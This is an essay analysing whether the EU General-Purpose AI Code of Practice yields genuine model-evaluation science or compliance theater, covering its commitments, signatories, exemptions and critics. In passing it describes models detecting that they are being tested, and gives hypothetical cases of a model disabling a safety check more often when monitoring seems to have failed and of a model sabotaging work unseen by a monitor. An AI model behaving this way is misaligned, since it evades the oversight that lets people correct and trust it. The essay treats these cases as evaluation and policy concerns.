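# Do Codes of Practice for General-Purpose AI Produce Evaluation Science or Compliance Theater?

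## What the EU Code requires and how to tell science from theater

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. A company that follows the Code can cite this as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. In one chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, developers commit to testing each model for certain large-scale dangers, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and explaining that decision to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them.

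The EU Code could greatly help researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) by producing better test methods and records of what goes wrong in use. It could also lead companies to write many documents that satisfy the AI Office but teach nobody anything. The outcome depends partly on how the rules work.

### The duties in the AI Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. A general-purpose AI model, typically a large language model, can competently perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.

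That definition is hard to apply to borderline models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing effort) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) typically takes that much computation.

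Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model belongs to the most capable class.

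Article 55 adds four duties for that class, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardized protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much testing is enough, and the Code is the Commission's main attempt to fill that gap.

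A model falls in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

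Providers can estimate training compute fairly easily, because it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter were more worried. In the statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of that chapter, they say they wrote it for some 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. A company at the frontier has research staff who can turn a duty to evaluate into real experiments, but a company whose model is two years behind must follow the same procedure and will probably just fill in the forms.

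### What signing does and does not secure

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. A company that signs, called a Signatory, can use the Code as a recognized way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means" and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The AI Office also undertook to treat Signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

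Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, the legal rule that a regulator must start by assuming the company complies. Only harmonised standards provide that presumption. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and according to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. So a Signatory that follows every measure in the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree. The Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on what the Act means.

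The Code has three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, Signatories fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, keep it for ten years, and answer requests within 14 days from companies that build on the model. The Copyright chapter requires, among other things, that web crawlers respect machine-readable signals that a site's owner does not want its content used. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that following this chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. Both chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers covered by Article 55, and nearly all of the dispute over evaluation science concerns it.

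### The ten commitments as one process

The Safety and Security chapter describes a cycle that a Signatory must complete at least once before placing a model on the market. The chapter's ten commitments are as follows.

1. The Signatory writes a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It reviews the Framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works.
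2. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose, and writes scenarios of how each could come about.
3. It analyzes each risk. This means gathering background information, running model evaluations (tests of what the model can do, tends to do or brings about), and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework, allowing a margin for error. It proceeds with the model only if the risks are acceptable.
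5. It builds in safety mitigations that hold up against people trying to defeat them, such as filters on what goes in and out of the model, or access for vetted users only.
6. It protects the model's parameters against theft, by reference to a stated goal about which attackers it must withstand. A model that is weaker than one already free for anyone to download is exempt.
7. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains the risks, the evaluations and the reasons for going ahead. The report is due when the model goes on the market, though a Signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days over the full one.
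8. It assigns responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, from the board down, and provides staff, money and computing power to match.
9. It tracks serious incidents, events involving the model that cause grave harm of the kinds listed in the Act, and reports them to the AI Office. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
10. It keeps records of all this, and publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports where assessing or reducing systemic risk makes that necessary.

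The process can return to earlier steps. If a Signatory finds at the fourth step that a risk is unacceptable, it adds mitigations and goes back to identifying and analyzing risks, so on paper a test result can stop a release. A serious incident after release can reopen the whole assessment, as can a near miss, which is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.

However, the Code gives no figure or description of how much risk is too much, so each Signatory sets its own limit. The Signatory must justify its risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

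Companies put four risks through the cycle regardless of what their own search finds. The first is that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident of that kind. The second, cyber offence, is that the model makes large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems easier. The third, harmful manipulation, is the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The fourth, loss of control, is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk is the closest to alignment research, and the chapter traces it to factors such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Several of these are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, which a test that only measures ability will miss.

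Other harms, such as those to mental health or privacy, enter the process only if the Signatory concludes that they stem from its model and are systemic.

One exemption could eliminate a good deal of evaluation. A Signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, if the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), and if nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. The Signatory then doesn't need independent external evaluators, who are free of the provider's financial, operational and management control, to test the model for that risk. The reference model may be any well-understood model that was on the market before July 2025, provided that nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It may therefore never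 have gone through the full process itself. The exemption is sensible for a small variant of an old model, but how far companies stretch it has to be judged from what they do.

### Who has signed, and since when the rules bind

In September 2026, the European Commission's list named 21 Signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and a number of small firms. The list had 28 companies in April, but eight had since dropped off and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change hardly matters for the safety chapter. Many of the remaining small firms probably have no model near the threshold either.

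Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the most demanding part of the Code. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*) and was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. On 1 August, De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had accepted a similarly named code on labeling AI-generated content, but that code does not cover evaluating models for systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open models, are also missing from the general-purpose list. All of these companies are still bound by Articles 53 and 55 for any in-scope model they place on the EU market.

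Since 2 August 2025, the duties have applied to every model newly placed on the market. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers, including fines, took effect, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An amending law of May 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. The record up to December 2026 therefore covers sixteen months of duties but only four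 months of enforcement.

### Five tests for science and theater

Evaluation science here means evaluation work that is valid, reproducible, and adds to what researchers know about models. Compliance theater is activity that satisfies the form of a rule without producing knowledge or changing a decision. Both terms describe pieces of work, so one company can do both, and a single Model Report can contain both.

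Reading the documents will often not be enough to tell science from theater. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the groups are right, a well-written report on a poor experiment can look much like a report on a good one. Five questions help tell good experiments from poor ones, and most of the answers are not in the report.

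*Is the output new?* It might be a new method, a measurement of something nobody had measured, or a finding that researchers did not expect. Running a familiar benchmark on a new model usually adds little beyond another score. The Code's signatories commit to open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and to evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary describes as going beyond common practice among providers. But a company can meet that standard with methods somebody else invented, so the rule could spread good methods widely without producing new ones.

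*Is the evaluation valid?* A model can fail a task because the testers gave it poor tools, or pass a safety test because it detected that it was being tested. The Code sets quality standards to address both problems. An outsider wants to know whether a second team would get the same result and whether the result predicts what the model does in ordinary use, but both are hard to find out.

*Can outsiders use it?* The AI Office receives the full Framework, and a Model Report redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets summaries that leave out security-sensitive and commercially sensitive material. Oddly, under the glossary, a Signatory can show that an evaluation is reproducible by securely giving the code and data to the AI Office, so an evaluation may count as reproducible even if no independent researcher has seen it. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified,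 since nobody should publish a working test of how well a model helps with a biological weapon. It seems fair to pass an evaluation on this test if its method or detailed results reach people who can build on them, even if they are a small vetted group.

*Does it change decisions?* A postponed release or an added safeguard is easy to recognize. It is harder to judge the case, surely the most common, in which a test finds nothing wrong and the release goes ahead as planned. One then has to ask whether the company wrote down beforehand what result would have stopped the release, and whether the test could have produced that result.

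*Would it exist without the Code?* Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks and test results before July 2025, so good work from them in 2026 does not in itself count in the Code's favor. A useless document that exists only because of the Code counts against it. This is the hardest of the five questions to answer, though timing and companies' own explanations help a little. Comparing the Signatories with Meta, a large developer that refused to sign, could at best show what the Code adds to the Act, because Article 55 of the Act binds Meta as well.

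An evaluation can be worth doing without meeting every criterion. If it is new, valid and open to others, it is science even if it changes no decision. A reliable in-house check that blocks a dangerous release is also valuable, though alignment researchers learn nothing from it. An evaluation is theater if it informs no one and could not have changed what the company did.

Two imagined cases show the difference. The evaluation in the first passes all five tests. Suppose a Signatory is about to release a model that writes software for hours without supervision. Until 2025 the company tested its models for help with weapons and hacking, and it now tests for loss of control only because the Code lists that risk. Its researchers suspect that models can too easily recognize the existing tests as tests. They build 2,000 tasks from real work logs and run each one twice, once with the company's monitoring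 switched on and once with signs in the logs that the monitoring has failed. The model disables a safety check in 4 of the monitored runs (0.2 percent) and 60 of the unmonitored ones (3 percent). An outside group repeats the experiment with its own tasks and finds a similar gap. The Framework had set a limit of 1 percent, so the company holds back unsupervised use until retraining lowers the rate, and it publishes the method with a sample of the tasks.

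A second company relies on a provision about the time between full assessments. Signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose themselves, and these evaluations need not meet the Code's quality standards. The company's Framework sets a trigger each time training compute doubles. At each one, a script runs the model on 500 multiple-choice questions about computer security and files the score. The questions have been on the public web for years, so the model may well have memorized the answers. Nobody outside the company sees the scores, and no score would lead to a closer look. The company has used the script since 2024, and signing the Code did not change the evaluation. The company meets the provision's requirement to run an automated evaluation at a defined trigger point, but the exercise fails all five tests. A small change could make it useful. If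 the Framework named a score that set off a full assessment, the same 500 questions could work as a crude alarm.

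## The case that the Code produces evaluation science

Three Chairs and six Vice-Chairs led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter and are named on the official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In a statement on publication day, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. They wrote mostly about what the Commission still had to do, with little defense of that claim.

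A fuller defense came a month later from Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, an organization that advises on AI risk management and rates companies' safety frameworks. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk to AI safety researchers, went through the chapter commitment by commitment. Taken together with the chapter's own text, the defenders' case makes four claims:

- A legal duty makes companies pay for evaluations that they would otherwise neglect.
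- The duty refers to the "state of the art", so it becomes more demanding as research improves.
- Companies must justify their choices to a regulator that can judge them.
- Methods and results spread among companies, outside evaluators and the regulator.

### A legal duty creates demand

A company that tests whether its model helps hackers pays the full cost of the test and of any delay to the release, but most of the people an attack would hurt are not its customers. The company may also find out something it would rather not know. Without outside requirements, it will probably do too little evaluation, especially of the kind that could embarrass it.

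Campos gave the example of companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities in their models. As he remembered it, somebody later tested the addresses and found that some companies replied but almost none fixed the problem. He thought the companies had put other work first, not that they were hostile to safety. Regulation makes safety a higher priority, and company representatives had told him that the Code ranked far above voluntary promises such as those made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. This is anecdotal, but one would expect a rule backed by fines to have this effect.

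Campos expected the largest gains in two neglected fields, risk modeling and risk estimation. Risk modeling describes how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation turns test results into a probability and a severity. He argued that companies have avoided publishing such estimates because it is terrible publicity to state the chance that somebody will use their product to kill a thousand people. The Code requires both kinds of work for every risk that a Signatory identifies, although a one-word estimate such as "moderate" can be enough. SaferAI works in both fields, so Campos has a stake in the prediction.

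Legal scholars call rules of this kind information-forcing. A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, or could find out more easily, but it has a reason not to look if the regulator can use the findings against it. An information-forcing rule counters this by penalizing ignorance. The best-known European example is REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports a ton or more of a substance a year must supply safety data before selling it.

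The Code contains a softer version of this. When a Signatory judges a risk, it must leave a safety margin that reflects the weaknesses of its assessment. Suppose its limit is a score of 50 percent on a test of dangerous abilities. It might release a model that scores 45 if it trusts the test, but might have to stop at 25 if it suspects that the test understates the model's abilities. A better test would then be worth paying for. A Signatory that cannot find a qualified independent external evaluator must likewise count the missing evidence as added uncertainty. But the Signatory sets the margin itself, so uncertainty widens it only as far as the AI Office insists.

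Lisa Soder and Ema Prović, of the European think tank interface, write in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that the Frameworks, Model Reports and incident logs might form a first empirical record of how frontier companies manage risk. Governments could use that record to learn which risk assessments predict anything.

These detailed requirements depend on companies signing the Code, because the Act itself requires evaluation only in general terms. The Code does not give signatories a "presumption of conformity," although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, credited it with one and called that a strong incentive to sign. The Code's other advantages were evidently enough to persuade most frontier developers to sign.

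### The standard rises with research

Three definitions in the chapter's glossary create the upward pressure. "Best practice" is whatever providers of the most capable models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, and a provider can meet that standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

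The chapter applies these words to different duties. Model evaluations, risk modeling, risk estimation and elicitation must be at least state of the art. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full capabilities so that a test does not understate them. Safety mitigations need only be appropriate. The chapter therefore sets its highest standard for measurement, the part that matters most for evaluation science.

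Best practice depends on what companies do, so it will be poor if they all test badly. The state of the art also depends on what universities and independent evaluators can do, so companies cannot keep it low by all doing little. Once companies adopt a new method, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art has to be something more advanced. On a strict reading, a method everyone uses could never be good enough, even when nothing better exists. The AI Office will presumably accept the best method available.

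The chapter's recitals, which set out the principles behind the commitments, soften the standard in two ways. A Signatory can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, so a weak model that fails every simple test does not need an elaborate one. A method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently also counts as an advance in the state of the art, so progress can reduce the work of compliance as well as add to it.

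Campos described the result for researchers as a "research-to-adoption pipeline". Before the Code, a researcher with a better test had to persuade a company to use it, and companies would probably have rejected an expensive one. Now the researcher can send the test to the AI Office, which might require it within 8 to 12 months. That timeline was Campos's guess, and it doesn't establish whether new test methods have appeared.

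The same pressure applies to models already on the market. A Signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The chapter's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods and new doubts about whether a test's results predict behavior outside the test. The Signatory must then repeat the parts of the full assessment that no longer hold. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless a model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools are unchanged. The six-month rule could therefore miss an unchanged model that looks more dangerous under a new test.

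Suppose that in March a Signatory tests a model on 40 simulated company networks, giving it a standard set of hacking tools and one attempt at each network. The model breaks into 6 of them, or 15 percent. The Framework sets the limit at 50 percent and the Signatory keeps a margin of 20 points, so scores up to 30 percent are acceptable and the model goes on sale.

In September a university group publishes a better elicitation technique, in which several copies of the model work in parallel, share notes and try again after each failure. With this technique the same model breaks into 18 of the 40 networks, or 45 percent, so the March figure measured what it could do with poor support. The new score is above the acceptable level, and the company's reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The company restricts the model's hacking abilities to vetted security professionals and repeats the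 test on the version that everyone else can use. That version breaks into 4 networks. The company then sends the AI Office an updated report with a log of the changes.

The new technique also affects a competitor planning a release in November. The competitor's elicitation must be state of the art and at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and those attackers can also read the university's paper.

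The weak point is the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe". If the new technique had raised the score only to 7 networks, the March report could have stood. The company can learn how much the technique raises the score only by running the test, and a company that never runs it might say it had no grounds for concern. The mechanism works best when someone outside the company runs the test and tells the AI Office.

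### Companies must justify themselves to a regulator

In its Model Report, a Signatory must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Scientists ordinarily state in advance what would prove them wrong, but companies rarely did so for AI risks. Campos made a similar point about the requirement to specify how a model should behave, arguing that a company cannot be surprised by its model, or learn from the surprise, if it made no prediction.

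The Signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An expert can learn a lot from five transcripts, for example that a model "failed" a hacking task because its tools crashed. Campos thought this requirement very smart because it gives the regulator a lot of information while requiring little of the company. When a listener asked how anyone would know the samples were random, he conceded that nobody could check directly. He was relying on large companies being reluctant to break the law, and on repeat offenders eventually getting caught.

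Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, doubts that access to documents is enough. The AI Office can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but the companies still partly define what counts as safe. They also decide what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly meets this objection. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for relying on a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method. But they provide this record only on request, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

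### Methods and results spread

In the recital on cooperation, Signatories recognize the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. This commits them to very little, but the AI Office has other ways to spread good practice. It receives every Signatory's full report, so it could notice that one company's test finds a problem that another's misses. Confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on, but it can ask the second company why its test is weaker.

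The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies discuss how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members considered how information on the real-world use of models could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

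Evaluators spread methods as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample Framework drawn mainly from the Code. METR put it in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. Copying it could bring a small company up to a decent standard quickly, or let the company skip the thinking that the Framework is supposed to record.

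Campos hoped the Code would give outside evaluators more bargaining power. A company can stop working with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and evaluators who fear this ask for too little. He thought the Code would reduce this problem but not solve it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, also supports the final Code. It expects that more transparency will promote independent evaluation, but it wants clearer guidance on what companies should publish.

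Some developers also defend the Code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), posted two days before enforcement began, OpenAI said that it had contributed to the Code and endorsed it, and pointed to its work on shared safety research and third-party evaluation. Much of what it described is older than the Code, including its Preparedness Framework of 2023. In a separate document published in May on how its practices align with EU and Californian rules, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation.

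Campos expected the Code to improve work at the best companies more than at the worst. He thought the worst would do as little as they could get away with, and that the EU alone would struggle to stop them. But even the best companies were unsystematic and some of their methods were behind, so they had plenty to improve. Others can also still adopt a new method if enforcement later weakens.

### The Chairs' conditions

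The Chairs and Vice-Chairs said the Commission had to take several further steps for the regime to succeed. Each step supports a particular part of the argument.

| Condition | What the Chairs asked for | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | Reviews on a regular cadence, such as every two years, emergency changes in rare cases, and continuous guidance | The rising standard: companies can dispute what is state of the art, and the fixed parts of the text, such as the list of four risks, go stale |
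| Narrow scope | Systemic-risk duties for about 5 to 15 providers | Justification: the AI Office has too many reports to examine any of them closely |
| Whistleblower channel | A dedicated channel that allows anonymous reports | Justification: the AI Office sees only what companies choose to write down |
| Foresight unit | Staff whose job is to follow frontier research | The rising standard: nobody at the AI Office notices that a better test exists |
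| More staff | 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall | Justification, and in time demand, because companies stop paying for work that nobody checks |
| International engagement | Closer work with other governments, with protection for trade secrets | The spread of results beyond the EU |

The European Commission has undertaken to review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined procedure for updating it. It has also begun to publish guidance. The Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk and supplies a detailed checklist. Such guidance makes the duty clearer, though a checklist for company boards does not by itself produce better experiments.

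The scope was already a problem when the Code appeared. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the compute threshold in July 2025. One company can have several such models, so this doesn't prove there were more than 15 providers, but the number was bound to grow. The Chairs suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capability, and giving companies a fast way to contest their classification. Narrowing the scope would barely reduce demand for evaluation, since it would mostly exempt the companies with the least to discover.

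Whistleblowers matter because a Model Report can be accurate and still omit an experiment that went badly. Campos called the loss of whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures. He said it was in three of the four drafts but not the last, probably because of pressure from companies, although he wasn't sure. The final text refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which Soder and Prović thought was unlikely to protect employees in the United States, where most frontier developers have their staff.

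The Chairs praised the people at the AI Office but said that urgent deadlines took up all their time, so nobody was assigned to follow the frontier. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment. It sought out leading researchers in person, including on trips to California, hired them quickly and paid them far more than is usual in government, even though it had no regulation to enforce. Without staff of that caliber, the AI Office would have to ask the companies it supervises what the state of the art is.

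## The case that the Code produces compliance theater

If the AI Office has to ask companies what good testing looks like, the companies end up writing the standard they must meet. Scholars described this problem in other fields long before AI regulation. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, studied the spread of auditing, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to bans on discrimination. Their work suggests that a rule can produce compliance theater even when nobody acts in bad faith.

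### Checking the checks

From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors can rarely watch the work, so they check the organization's system for controlling it. The organization then has a reason to build a system that is easy to check. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from the real work, so that auditors learn little, or reshape the work to suit the paperwork. The audit reassures people either way, which is why Power called audits "rituals of verification".

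In an article for The Independent, published alongside his earlier pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, Power wrote that audits, "often very demanding ones", were needed to prevent fraud and waste. But he objected to a narrow kind of audit that pushed out other kinds of accountability, especially public and face-to-face ones.

The Code fits Power's description in places. A Signatory reviews its own Framework at least once a year, including whether the company has followed it. The company lists its own lapses and writes its own plan to prevent more. Its Model Report describes tests that the company mostly designed, ran and scored itself. Officials who only read these documents are checking a company's account of its own checks. Tests by outside evaluators or the AI Office could change this, but only if they happen often enough to catch a bad report.

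### How a law comes to mean what companies already do

American civil rights law banned discrimination at work in the 1960s without spelling out what a fair employer looks like. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, described what followed, roughly in this order:

1. Lawyers and personnel managers interpreted the law for employers. They recommended visible structures, such as antiharassment policies and grievance procedures.
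2. Employers copied these structures from one another until most large firms had them.
3. Managers ran the structures with business goals in mind. They might treat a complaint about discrimination as a personality clash to smooth over.
4. Employees and their lawyers came to see the structures as signs of fairness, which discouraged some of them from suing.
5. Judges who met the same structures in case after case began to accept them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

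Eventually, the law required roughly what employers were already doing. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates come to define what it requires.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, or when they had to rule on something about the employer that they couldn't observe. The opinions show what judges accepted, but not how many of those employers discriminated.

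The finding about unobservable things is the most worrying for AI evaluation. A test can show what a model did, but nobody can directly observe whether it would resist a later change to its goals. In that respect, a model's propensities are more like an employer's motives than a car's exhaust fumes, and officials who can't measure them will be tempted to rely on paperwork about them.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favor symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. The Code meets all three to some degree. Its ambiguity is mostly in words such as "appropriate". Outcomes are hard to measure because the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is weak evidence that the tests were good.

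Intermediaries have already produced guides such as *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which summarizes more than 40 regulatory documents for people in industry. The guide counts current best practices as "state of the art", whereas the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. It also describes the Code's trigger points as computing thresholds at which more regulation applies, although they are checkpoints that a company picks for its own lighter tests. These errors are small, but a manager who relied on the guide could aim below the Code's standard.

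The Code's glossary builds in some legal endogeneity by letting leading providers settle among themselves what counts as best practice, though not what counts as state of the art.

The comparison with American courts has limits. Judges are generalists who hear one dispute at a time, and only when somebody sues. The AI Office has technical staff, sees every Signatory's reports side by side and can ask for more evidence. Edelman's sequence also took decades, so four months of enforcement can't confirm or refute it. Her work is most useful for suggesting where to look for trouble, and the Code's text has several such places.

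### Companies choose their own limits

A Signatory may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but the Signatory decides what acceptable means. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Dutch organization ALLAI, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin object that this "leaves too much room for interpretation". They fear that companies will gradually accept more risk.

Suppose two companies test whether their models can sabotage a software project without a monitoring program noticing. The first sets its risk tier at a 20 percent success rate and the second at 90 percent. Both models succeed in 35 percent of attempts. The first company must add the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier, while the second can release its model as it is. Yet both tiers are measurable and refer to capabilities, and the second company has a tier that its model has not reached, as required.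 If a later model scores 92 percent, the second company could try to add a new tier at 97 percent and loosen the safeguards for the old one.

Defenders can point to three duties that make this harder. A Signatory must justify how its tiers keep risks acceptable, which would be difficult with a figure of 90 percent. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and if the next tier is implausibly far off, the forecast will be implausible too. Whenever it changes its Framework, it must also send the AI Office the new version with a log of what changed and why. An official comparing both Frameworks would quickly notice the difference between 20 and 90 percent.

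There is also no agreed figure the Code could have used instead. A limit written into the text in July 2025 would have been a guess, and companies could have trained their models to score just below it. Self-set limits are therefore defensible as a starting point, but they become theater if the AI Office never objects to one.

### What counts as "appropriate"

The Code requires a Signatory's risk scenarios, trigger points, safety margin, mitigations and monitoring after release to be "appropriate". In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that what companies do in practice will therefore depend on their own assessment of what is suitable and necessary. The Code lists possible safeguards but doesn't require any particular one. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that this flexibility may help the rules adapt over time, but they also expect it to produce conflicting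 interpretations and make enforcement harder.

The chapter does define "appropriate" in places. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, at least 20 business days count as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams should have relevant expertise, such as a PhD, having developed a widely used test method, or three years of experience in the field. Under one recital, readers should interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company could not easily defend a safeguard that fits the wording but does nothing. But another recital makes the level of scrutiny and detail proportionate to the risk, and the company makes the first estimate of that risk.

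The rules on who is responsible for systemic risk would probably have interested Edelman most, because they rely on the kind of visible structures that American judges learned to accept. The chapter presumes that a Signatory has allocated responsibility properly if a board committee oversees systemic risk, executives own it, another executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it, and somebody such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include clear messages from the leadership and an annual reminder to staff about the whistleblower policy.

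Defenders can fairly reply that the presumption covers only the allocation of responsibility, and that a company that qualifies for it still has to test its model. The structures must also suit the risks and have adequate resources. A chief risk officer who doesn't run a product may well ask better questions than one who does. But an official can confirm in an afternoon that the committee exists, and would need much longer to find out whether it has ever delayed a release.

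### Could a series of models escape outside testing?

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models excuses a company from outside testing before release and from giving outside evaluators free access to the model afterward to study the risk in question. The company also need not publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company no longer has to update the report every six months. The company must still do its own assessment of the model and justify the exemption to the AI Office. But without a required public summary, outsiders may never learn that the company used the exemption.

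The worry is that small steps add up. Suppose a company put model A on the market in May 2025, and A solves 40 of the 100 tasks on a short hacking benchmark. Model B, released in the autumn, solves 42. The company says this minor gain adds no material risk and treats B as similarly safe. Model C solves 44, and the company compares it with B. After nine such steps, model J solves 58. The models have become far better at hacking through steps that each looked unimportant, and no outside evaluator has had to test any of them for hacking since A.

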